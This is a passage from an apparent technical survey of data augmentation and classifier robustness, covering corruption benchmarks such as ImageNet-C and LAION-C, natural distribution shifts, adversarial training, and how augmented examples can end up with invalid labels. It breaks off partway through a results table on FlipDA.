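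AugMix, which blends several mildly altered copies of a photograph, lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. It also reduced the error on undisturbed photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. The corruption error fell the most for contrast, from 79 to 58, and for motion blur, from 84 to 66. (The starting score of 80.6 is 3.9 points worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for the same type of network. That is about a third of AugMix's gain, so scores from different papers are not safely comparable.)

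On CIFAR-10-C, one network's error fell from 26.9% to 17.0% when each photograph went through a single random chain of operations. Blending several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for treating copies of the same photograph differently reduced it to 11.2%. The random operations alone therefore accounted for well over half of the gain. Cutout and CutMix, which blank out or replace part of a picture, did not help against corruptions. Averaged over four networks, the error was 30.2% with Cutout and 30.3% with CutMix, compared with 29.0% for standard training. Both methods did slightly reduce the error on undisturbed photographs.

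Training with patches of uniform noise lowered the ImageNet-C score to 74.3. The corruption error fell by 12 points on each of the three kinds of noise, but by only 3 points on motion blur and zoom blur, and not at all on fog. One of the three kinds of noise, impulse noise, is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so training on uniform noise carried over to some extent, unlike in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. The two studies differ in the strength of the noise, the share of the picture it covers and the number of classes, and it is unclear which difference matters.

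### Corruptions that don't resemble the augmentations

AugMix leaves out the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that the test corruptions still resemble its training images. Blending several shifted copies of a photograph produces something very like motion blur. In the paper's experiment, networks trained on blended geometric changes handled motion blur much better than an ordinary network, while blended colour changes brought no improvement.

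To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues represent each transformation $t$ by its average effect on the features $g$ from the last hidden layer of a separately trained network:

$$v(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(t(x)) - g(x)\big].$$

The distance between a set $A$ of sampled augmentations and a corruption type $C$ is then the distance from the average corruption to the nearest augmentation:

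$$d(A,C) = \min_{a\in A}\,\big\lVert v(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[v(c)]\big\rVert.$$

They use the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a few similar copies are enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. The network did far better than the coverage bound guarantees for such a small share of similar copies.

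Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations and compared each combination's distance to a corruption with the network's error on that corruption. Smaller distances went with lower errors, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The measure worked badly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies a lot between photographs.

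They then built a second test set, ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$, by choosing the ten corruptions least like those in ImageNet-C from 30 candidates. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would do about equally well on both test sets, and they fixed this procedure before seeing results for any augmentation method. The table shows plain error rates for a ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's. The last column divides each method's gain over ordinary training on the new set by its gain on the old one.

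| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen operations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (repainted photographs) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT (adversarially learned noise) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
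| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Methods that apply a wide range of alterations generally kept more of their gain than methods that add noise. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the networks for ANT and DeepAugment came from other papers and were trained with different settings.

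The new corruptions were not simply harder, since networks whose robustness came mainly from a better architecture or more data did not consistently do worse on them. One of these networks, a vision transformer, had a lower error on the new set (41.1%) than on the old one (44.5%).

The benefit also varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Without two of the ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian's average would have been 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. A benchmark of ten or fifteen corruptions is therefore a small sample of what could go wrong. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruptions as developers split examples, using one set to choose an augmentation and a dissimilar set for the final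 test.

### Natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including new photographs that nobody had altered. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted test set from its accuracy on the ordinary one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

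$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

If standard models with 76% accuracy on ordinary photographs usually reach 64% on the new ones, a model that scores 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

A model's accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a repeat collection of that test set. On the natural shifts, most robustness methods, including augmentation, did no better than this accuracy predicted, and success on synthetic corruptions was at best a weak guide to success on natural shifts. A few augmentation methods beat the prediction on one set of video frames. Among accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, and they beat the prediction by only about one or two points. More data did not always help, since one model trained on 300 million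 images did slightly worse than predicted.

Adversarial training shows why effective robustness is not enough by itself. Taori and colleagues also tested models on the frame they did worst on in a short stretch of video, where neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. Their accuracy fell less from frame to frame than that of the same type of network without adversarial training, but it started lower and was still, on average, 8.5 and 0.7 points behind on the worst frames.

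In the study that introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues challenged the conclusion that augmentation doesn't help with natural shifts. They collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. AugMix reduced this to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. With both, the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes went from 7.9% to 8.0%, so a general improvement in accuracy can't explain the gain. Simple noise augmentation helped much less (62.1%), as did pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data (62.8%). Adversarial training raised the error to 68.6%.

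They found no such benefit on photographs of shop fronts. They trained models to identify the type of business using photographs from the United States, Mexico and Canada. On shop fronts in France, error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used. French shops differ in architecture and design, and blending images or changing their colours does not imitate those differences.

The resemblance between the augmentation and the shift can explain both results. Paintings differ from photographs mainly in texture and colour, which AugMix and DeepAugment alter. Mintun and colleagues propose the same explanation for the disagreement between the two studies, although they did not test it on natural shifts. On this view, knowing that a shift is natural is not enough to predict whether augmentation will help. Software can exactly copy the effect of a turned belt sensor, which is a natural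 shift, but a frail person's gait is harder to copy, as the French shop fronts are.

### Adversarial attacks

Earlier studies reported that mixing methods such as mixup and CutMix made networks harder to attack. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that those studies always combined the mixing method with classical augmentation, such as flips and rotations, and usually tried only one proportion of augmented examples.

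They separated the two effects by training networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and with each method plus rotations, flips and colour changes. They varied the share of augmented examples from 10% to 100% and attacked the networks with projected gradient descent. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, an eighth of the limit Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

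Used alone, mixup, CutMix and Manifold MixUp (which blends a network's internal signals instead of its inputs) all left the network easier to attack than training without any augmentation. The damage grew with the share of augmented examples. Cutout was slightly harmful, and images from a diffusion model made little difference. Classical augmentation alone clearly improved robustness. Combinations of classical and newer methods also beat training without augmentation, but that doesn't show that the newer methods helped. In the summary by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, adding mixup or CutMix to the classical methods reduced the improvement.

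CutMix and Manifold MixUp made the networks considerably more accurate on undisturbed photographs but easier to attack. To find out why, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues picked random points at a small fixed distance from each test image and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed more often in the networks that were easier to attack. So mixing doesn't necessarily produce the smoothness around each example that small input noise should encourage.

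This evidence does not show that even the classical methods can replace adversarial training, because the attacks were weak and the study did not compare the two. Adversarial training also works badly as a substitute for augmentation. In the AugMix experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, it reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%.

### Models trained on web images

Most of these results come from networks trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR. Many newer vision models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, including noisy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer measures how such models handle unfamiliar inputs. A high score may only mean that the model was trained on similar corruptions. ImageNet-R has the same problem, since large web image collections contain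 drawings and paintings.

Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. The test has 16 classes and more than 130,000 images. These images are further from LAION, a large web collection, than ImageNet-C's are, as measured in the features of a web-trained model (a distance of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C).

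Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on LAION-C. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most distortions, whereas in 2018 Geirhos and colleagues found people more robust on nearly every distortion they tested. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how the best current models would perform.

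One of their experiments bears directly on whether augmentation can still add anything after web-scale pretraining. They took a large model pretrained on about two billion web images and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
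| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undisturbed | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy on the distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on undisturbed photographs fell by 0.6 points. So augmentation can still help a large pretrained model a great deal if the pretraining data lacked the disturbance and the developer knows what it is. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only to check that the distorted images were still recognisable in principle, and they advise against training on LAION-C to improve robustness. They trained and tested on the same six distortions, so the result is comparable to training and testing a network on the same noise. It doesn't show whether a general method such as AugMix would help the model with a seventh distortion absent from both the pretraining data and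 the augmentation.

### Outliers and attacks in time series

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Time Series Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, tested augmentation against disturbances that the augmentations did not imitate. They took 5,000 week-long series, sampled every five minutes, from Alibaba Cloud's monitoring system and trained a network to decide whether a series had a repeating seasonal pattern. The augmentations were cropping, warping and flipping the sign. The test series contained one of three kinds of outlier: short spikes, sudden steps to a new level, or gradual slopes.

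| Outliers in the test series | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 96.26% | 96.37% |
| Steps | 93.70% | 95.62% |
| Slopes | 95.84% | 96.16% |

A fifth of the series, or 1,000, were used for testing, so the gain amounts to about 19 series on steps, three on slopes and one on spikes. The last two are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain on steps removes nearly a third of the errors and is more likely to be real. A general rise in accuracy alone probably doesn't explain it, since that should have helped with spikes too. Resemblance between the augmentations and the shift doesn't obviously explain it either, because none of the three augmentations adds a step. Wen and colleagues did not test the augmentations separately, so the cause remains unknown.

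In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Han (2025) used augmentation as a defence against attacks. The five methods are adding noise to random measurements, adding Gaussian noise to all of them, setting random measurements to zero, setting whole segments to zero, and smoothing the series. Unlike ordinary augmentation, these methods also alter the input when the trained classifier makes a prediction, so after an attacker calculates a gradient, the next prediction may use a differently altered input.

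These methods add little training time. On the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series datasets, the slowest of the five, zeroing segments, added 14.07%. But all five reduced clean accuracy, from 82.3% to between 75.2% and 81.3%, and zeroing segments reduced it the most. Han reports robustness only for combinations of the methods, so it is unclear how much robustness zeroing segments alone provides for the extra training time.

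The best combination trains six networks, one with each method and one with none, and averages their outputs. Han attacked it with changes of at most 0.1 per measurement and compared it with adversarial training:

| | No defence | Adversarial training | Six-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy under a single gradient-sign step | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
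| Accuracy under an iterated gradient-sign attack (BIM) | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Accuracy under projected gradient descent | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Training time relative to no defence | 1 | 22 | 6.5 |

The ensemble was more accurate than adversarial training under five of the six attacks and took less than a third as long to train. With a different network on a subset of the datasets, it was more accurate under all six. But it takes 6.5 times as long to train as a single undefended network, and every prediction requires running six networks, which matters on a battery-powered sensor.

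It is unclear how much of this protection comes from augmentation. Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy with or without augmentation, and Han did not compare the ensemble with six networks trained without it. Choosing one of the methods at random for each pass through a single network gave 54.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent, nearly matching the ensemble, but clean accuracy fell to 62.1%. The random alterations may protect the classifier partly by making its gradient unreliable. An attacker could counter that by averaging the gradient over many random draws, but none of Han's six attacks was designed to do so.

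## When does an augmented example have an invalid label?

Whether a label is valid depends on what decides the correct class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, imagine a labelling oracle $\mathcal O$ that gives every possible input its true class, or the symbol $\bot$ if the input belongs to no class. An augmented example $x'$ that keeps its source's label $y$ has a valid label if $\mathcal O(x') = y$ and an invalid one otherwise. Nobody has such an oracle, so we have to use a reference labeller instead, which can be a measurement, the true class probabilities or an expert.

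### Choosing a reference labeller

Measurement is the least disputable way to determine a label, but developers often can't repeat it for an altered example. For instance, a video can show whether a volunteer fell, but there is no video of the same fall at half strength because nobody made that movement. Measurement works better when software can compute the class from the altered input. Suppose a heart recording counts as "fast" above 100 beats per minute. Playing a recording of 90 beats per minute a fifth faster raises the rate to 108, which makes the label "normal" invalid. Software can detect this without anyone inspecting the trace.

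Another possible reference is the rule that always picks the most probable class under the true class probabilities, $P(y \mid x)$. Developers don't know these probabilities, which are defined only for inputs that can occur. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, point out that some inputs can't be associated with any label. If no movement could produce a trace, it makes little sense to ask how probable it is that a fall produced it.

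An expert can judge any input, including one that belongs to no class, but this is slow and, for sensor signals, unreliable. For images, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) used human labellers to find altered pictures whose class had changed. It concludes that label errors can be eliminated only if people label the altered pictures or if the alterations can't change the class, which is very limiting.

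Adversarial training can penalise a classifier for being right, because its search never checks the true class. To prevent this, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, add a condition to the search, where $g$ is the reference labeller:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,\;\; g(x+\delta)=g(x)} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big).$$

Suppose $g$ always picks the most probable class. Suggala and colleagues prove that minimising the ordinary error together with this restricted adversarial error then gives a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Without the restriction, their proof needs a margin between the classes, meaning that almost no input may have another input within $\varepsilon$ that $g$ puts in a different class. However, the restricted search has to evaluate $g$ on every candidate, and a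 developer who could do that easily would hardly need to train a classifier.

### When experts disagree

Tramèr and colleagues showed altered digits to 40 people and counted the class as changed only if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had four labellers judge altered photographs and accepted the original label if two of the four chose it, or if one chose it with high confidence. Both rules favour the original label. For example, if half of the 40 people saw an altered 3 as a 3 and half saw it as a 5, the first rule would not count the class as changed, although the label "3" would be doubtful.

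Another option is to keep the disagreement as a soft label. CIFAR-10H, for example, contains about 51 people's judgements of each CIFAR-10 test photograph. If 60% of people see a cat in the source and 40% see a dog, the soft label is still valid for an altered copy as long as people split the same way over it. A different split means that the alteration has changed something that matters to the class. Comparing the votes therefore separates damage from ambiguity that was already in the source.

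This only works if people disagree because of the picture and not because they are careless. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) checked this by showing people some blended pictures twice and asking for the proportions of the blend each time. The two answers typically differed by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

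### Another class, several classes or none

An invalid label can mean that the example now belongs to another class, is ambiguous between classes, or belongs to no class. In the first case, relabelling the example with its new class corrects the error. An ambiguous example could get a soft label. If the example belongs to no class, none of the available labels is correct, so relabelling can't repair it.

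A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and at 90 degrees it could be either digit. Guo and colleagues note that rotation augmentation assumes the true label doesn't depend on the angle. For digits, this assumption holds only for small angles.

A random crop can cause all three failures. If a photograph labelled "dog" shows a dog and a ball on a lawn, a crop of only the ball belongs to another class, provided the task has a class for balls. A crop of only a patch of fur could come from a dog or a cat, and a crop of only grass belongs to no class. Small objects are the easiest to lose. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even a change that is small in Euclidean distance can cover a small object completely.

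In anomaly detection, augmentation can turn a normal example into an anomaly. Wen and Keyes (2019), in *Time Series Anomaly Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Transfer Learning*, warn that one of their augmentations, random mutation between several series, can break a periodic pattern. If the detector is meant to find broken patterns, the altered copy is an anomaly labelled "normal". Wen and Keyes also damaged synthetic series on purpose, for example by breaking their cycles, and labelled the damaged stretches as anomalies. The same kind of damage can therefore produce a useful training example or an invalid label, depending on whether the label changes with it.

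The most common failure seems to depend on how the method chooses its alterations. In *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017) searched at random for sequences of ordinary transformations that would move CIFAR-10 photographs into another class, according to a trained model. The results rarely looked like the other class, but many no longer looked like normal pictures. Ratner and colleagues therefore assume that a transformed example either keeps its class or falls into a "null class", and use this assumption to learn better transformations. The assumption is less safe for adversarial methods. Among the altered photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, 39% clearly showed an object of the wrong class. They called the rest ambiguous, a category that includes pictures with no recognisable object.

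### What the radius can and can't prove

Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be two examples of different classes at a distance $d$, and let the perturbation set of each contain everything within a distance $r$ of it. If $r$ is greater than $d/2$, the sets overlap, because the midpoint is $d/2$ from both examples. If $r$ is less than $d/2$, they can't overlap, because a point within $r$ of both examples would put the examples at most $2r$ apart, which is less than $d$. Once $r$ reaches $d$, the set around $x_a$ contains $x_b$.

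If only the peak matters, $d$ for the belt sensor is 1.7 g, the difference between the weakest fall (3.2 g) and the strongest everyday activity (1.5 g). With a radius of 1 g, copies of the fall can peak from 2.2 to 4.2 g, and copies of the everyday activity from 0.5 to 2.5 g. A copy that peaks at 2.3 g could therefore have either label. If training includes 2.3 g copies with each label, at least one of the labels is invalid, and no classifier can agree with both.

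But overlap doesn't show which label is invalid. If the reference labeller calls a peak of 2.3 g a fall, only the copy made from the everyday activity has an invalid label. Overlap also doesn't show that training will ever produce a copy in that region. Suppose two series differ by $d$ at each of ten measurements, and the radius is $0.6d$ in the maximum norm. A random copy lands in the overlap only if all ten measurements move at least $0.4d$ towards the other series. If every change within the radius is equally likely, the chance is one in six for each measurement and about one in 60 million for all ten. An adversarial search, however, would move directly into the overlap if that raised the loss.

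The absence of overlap doesn't prove that the labels are valid either. If the reference labeller counts only peaks above 3 g as falls, a radius of 0.3 g already allows an invalid copy that peaks at 2.9 g, although the two perturbation sets are nowhere near each other. The limit that matters is the size of the smallest change that moves an example into another class, which Tramèr and colleagues define as

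$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}.$$

This limit differs from example to example, and the radius may need to be even smaller to exclude inputs that belong to no class. The distance to the nearest collected example of another class is only an upper bound on $\varepsilon^*(x)$. If the radius is at least that distance, the perturbation set contains an invalid copy, provided the other example's label is correct. With a smaller radius, the set may still contain invalid copies.

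Direction matters as well as size. Lowering the peak of the weakest fall by 1.7 g makes it look like an everyday activity, but raising it by 1.7 g makes it look like a harder fall. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show the same with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a change in saturation, each of which altered some pixel by 240 out of 255, left the fruit recognisable, while a fourth change of the same size produced a picture of another class. They propose measuring an alteration $\delta$ by how far it goes towards another class:

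$$\sup_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Here $u$ runs over all directions in which a large enough step would change the class, and $g(x,u)$ is the distance to the class boundary in that direction. A value below 1 means the altered example is still in its original class. Computing the value exactly requires knowing the boundary. The practical version estimates the directions from training examples of other classes, so it can miss a boundary that lies much closer than those examples.

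A distance measure that always ranked inputs of the same class as closer than inputs of other classes would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone with such a measure could classify every input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

### How far apart image classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance between examples of different classes in four image datasets, using the maximum norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. It calls classes $r$-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart.

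| Dataset | Common radius in experiments | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All four radii are below half the distance, so the perturbation sets don't overlap. The figure for house numbers leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two identical ones with different labels and a very noisy one. Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of the ImageNet classes, has a few similar exceptions.

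Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. Other researchers had argued that robustness must reduce accuracy. The classifier in the proof chooses the class with the closest member. This works because a copy less than $r$ from its source is less than $r$ from the source's class and more than $r$ from every other class. But the proof treats the source's label as the correct label for the copy, and doesn't show that a person would agree.

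The maximum norm also makes the classes look further apart than they are in any useful sense. A distance of 0.212 between two photographs means only that at least one pixel value differs by that much, and photographs of different things nearly always differ by more than that somewhere. Yang and colleagues also measured collected examples, not all the images that could exist. Pictures near the boundary may simply be too rare to appear in the datasets. (Distances between classes in time-series data need separate measurements, since the images say nothing about them.)

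### When the class changes but the model's answer doesn't

An ordinary adversarial example changes a model's answer without changing the true class. An invariance-based adversarial example does the opposite. In the version by Tramèr and colleagues, it is an input $x^*$ near a correctly classified $x$ such that

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal O(x^*)\notin\{\mathcal O(x),\,\bot\}, \qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

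If adversarial training with radius $\varepsilon$ produced such an input, it would label the input with the class of $x$, and the label would be invalid.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea without a limit on the distance. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second picture and ran the network backwards. The image it produced looked like the second picture but received exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A similar attack also worked on a standard network.

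A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), showed that robustness to small changes can make this problem worse. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same answer, so no attack can change it, but the answer is wrong whenever an alteration changes the class. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first converts every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. This makes it very robust in the maximum norm, but the conversion can make an image that a person reads as a 4 identical to a 1.

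Tramèr and colleagues then tested how often small changes alter the class that people see. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the most similar one, and changed the test digit to look more like it. When the program could change a limited number of pixels by any amount, 55 of the 100 digits became a different digit according to the 70% rule. The successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

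In the maximum norm, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, people saw a different digit in 21% of the images altered by the program and 26% of those that one of the researchers altered by hand. This happened even though perturbation sets of radius 0.3 around digits of different classes do not overlap, since Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between classes in MNIST is more than 0.6. With a limit of 0.4, the figures rose to 37% for the program and 88% for alterations by hand. The raters were reliable, with all of them agreeing on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and over 90% agreeing on the other two.

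A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not prevent errors on these images. Another team had trained a model and proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it keeps the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program altered within this limit, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with the raters 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people see a different digit.

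MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, and 0.3 is a large change. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid labels on CIFAR-10 at its usual, much smaller radius of 8/255. Perturbation sets in that dataset start to overlap only at about 27/255. They attacked a very robust model, which still classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, labelled the 2,629 altered photographs it got wrong. By the rule described above, 727 were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In about 280 of these, the attacked model and most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class.

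The study used only three human labellers, all from the research team, and some of the photographs were hard to recognise even before the attack. But every labeller did clearly worse on the altered photographs than on the originals, so the attack caused much of the confusion. The model's robustness probably contributed too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. This fits the earlier argument that an adversarial search picks more invalid copies as the classifier improves. The study mainly concerns test images, but preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images.

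### Manifold intrusion

Methods that blend two examples can produce invalid labels even though they use no radius or search. Guo and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the set of all inputs that have a class. Manifold intrusion occurs when a blended example coincides with a real example in this set but has a different label. For instance, blending a handwritten 1 with a 5 can produce an image that looks much like real 8s in the dataset, but Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5".

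Guo and colleagues assume that every real example has exactly one correct class. Mixup's divided label is therefore wrong whenever a blend of two classes lands on the data manifold, even if it lands on one of the two original classes. If a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat looks exactly like a real dog, its label should be 100% dog. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) uses a narrower definition, which requires the blend to land on a third class. The 8 meets both definitions, but the dog meets only the broader one. Guo and colleagues' method, AdaMixup, tries to learn which blending weights avoid these invalid labels.

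People's judgements of blended photographs suggest that mixup's labels are often inaccurate even when the blend doesn't match a real example. Collins and colleagues showed 81 people blended CIFAR-10 photographs, told them which two classes each one contained and asked for the proportions. The typical answers followed an S-shaped curve instead of mixup's straight line, so people tended to see the dominant picture as more dominant than it was. The difference from mixup's labels could be much larger for individual blends, and people judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird on average.

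In a smaller study, Collins and colleagues didn't tell labellers which two classes were in each blend. Eight people labelled 100 blends, with two people per picture, and put 38.3% of the probability on classes that were not in the blend. The procedure may have raised this figure because it spread some probability over every class that a person had not ruled out. Some of the CIFAR-10 photographs may also have been hard to recognise even before blending, because they are so small.

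## What do invalid labels do to the trained classifier?

A copy with an invalid label resembles one class but is labelled as another. The classifier is therefore trained on similar inputs with conflicting labels, which makes it less confident about them. If the invalid copies outnumber the genuine examples of the class they resemble, the classifier learns the wrong label.

### One input with two labels

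Take an input $x$ whose true class is B. Let $b$ be the density of genuine B examples at $x$ in the augmented training distribution, and let $a$ be the density of copies there that came from class A and kept the label "A". If the classifier gives A the probability $p$, these examples add the following to the average log-loss:

$$-a\ln p - b\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative, $-a/p + b/(1-p)$, is zero at

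$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $b$ is three times $a$, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives B a probability of 75%. The average loss on these examples is then $-(0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75) = 0.56$, and training cannot lower it further. A classifier that gave B 99% would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 1.16. Without the invalid copies, the loss could approach zero.

For the belt sensor, suppose the training data contain 300 hard sit-downs with a certain kind of trace, and scaling turns 100 recorded falls into the same kind of trace. The classifier should then learn to give such a trace a 25% probability of being a fall. It still correctly ranks a sit-down as more probable, but a device that calls for help whenever the probability of a fall exceeds 20% would raise a false alarm at every such sit-down. If the scaled falls outnumber the sit-downs, the most probable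 class is wrong too. This could easily happen if the developer makes five scaled copies of each fall because falls are rare. There would then be 500 scaled falls to 300 sit-downs, and the probability of a fall would rise to 62.5%.

Balancing the two densities assumes that the classifier can't tell the invalid copies from the genuine examples. If it can, it may fit every label exactly, including the invalid ones. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves that a model that fits all its augmented labels must differ from the true labelling rule if any of those labels are invalid. The proof applies to any kind of signal, including time series.

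### Why random label errors do less harm

Suppose a labeller randomly swaps 1% of the labels in a dataset with two well-separated classes. The best probability for a classifier to give the wrong class is then 1% for every input, so the most probable class is still correct. This holds as long as the labeller swaps fewer than half of the labels.

Augmentation concentrates its labelling errors near the borders between classes. If one pass through the data uses 10,000 examples and 1% have invalid labels, 100 examples are mislabelled. If all 100 are scaled falls that land among 60 genuine sit-downs, 62.5% of the examples in that region are labelled as falls, and the classifier learns to call all of them falls. Randomly swapping 1% of the labels would mislabel only about one of those 60 sit-downs.

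Random augmentation also repeats its labelling errors. A labelling mistake in the collected data affects one fixed example, which a flexible network can memorise without changing its predictions on other inputs. Random augmentation draws new copies in every pass, so after 100 passes the network has trained on 10,000 different scaled falls in the same region, all with the same wrong label. The network can't fit these as isolated exceptions, because they form a consistent pattern. Adversarial augmentation can make this worse, since its search tends to select invalid copies.

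### Correcting the labels

One way to measure the harm is to keep the altered examples and change only their labels. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) did this in *FlipDA* for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They augmented 32 training examples with EDA, which makes simple random edits such as deleting words. EDA deleted "rabies" from one sentence about a confirmed case of rabies. The sentence no longer implied that a case of rabies had been confirmed, but the altered example kept the label "entailment".

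Zhou and colleagues identified the copies with invalid labels, then either replaced those copies with the original examples or corrected their labels. They trained two language models, ALBERT and the larger DeBERTa:

| Training data | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 61.40 | 81.95 |
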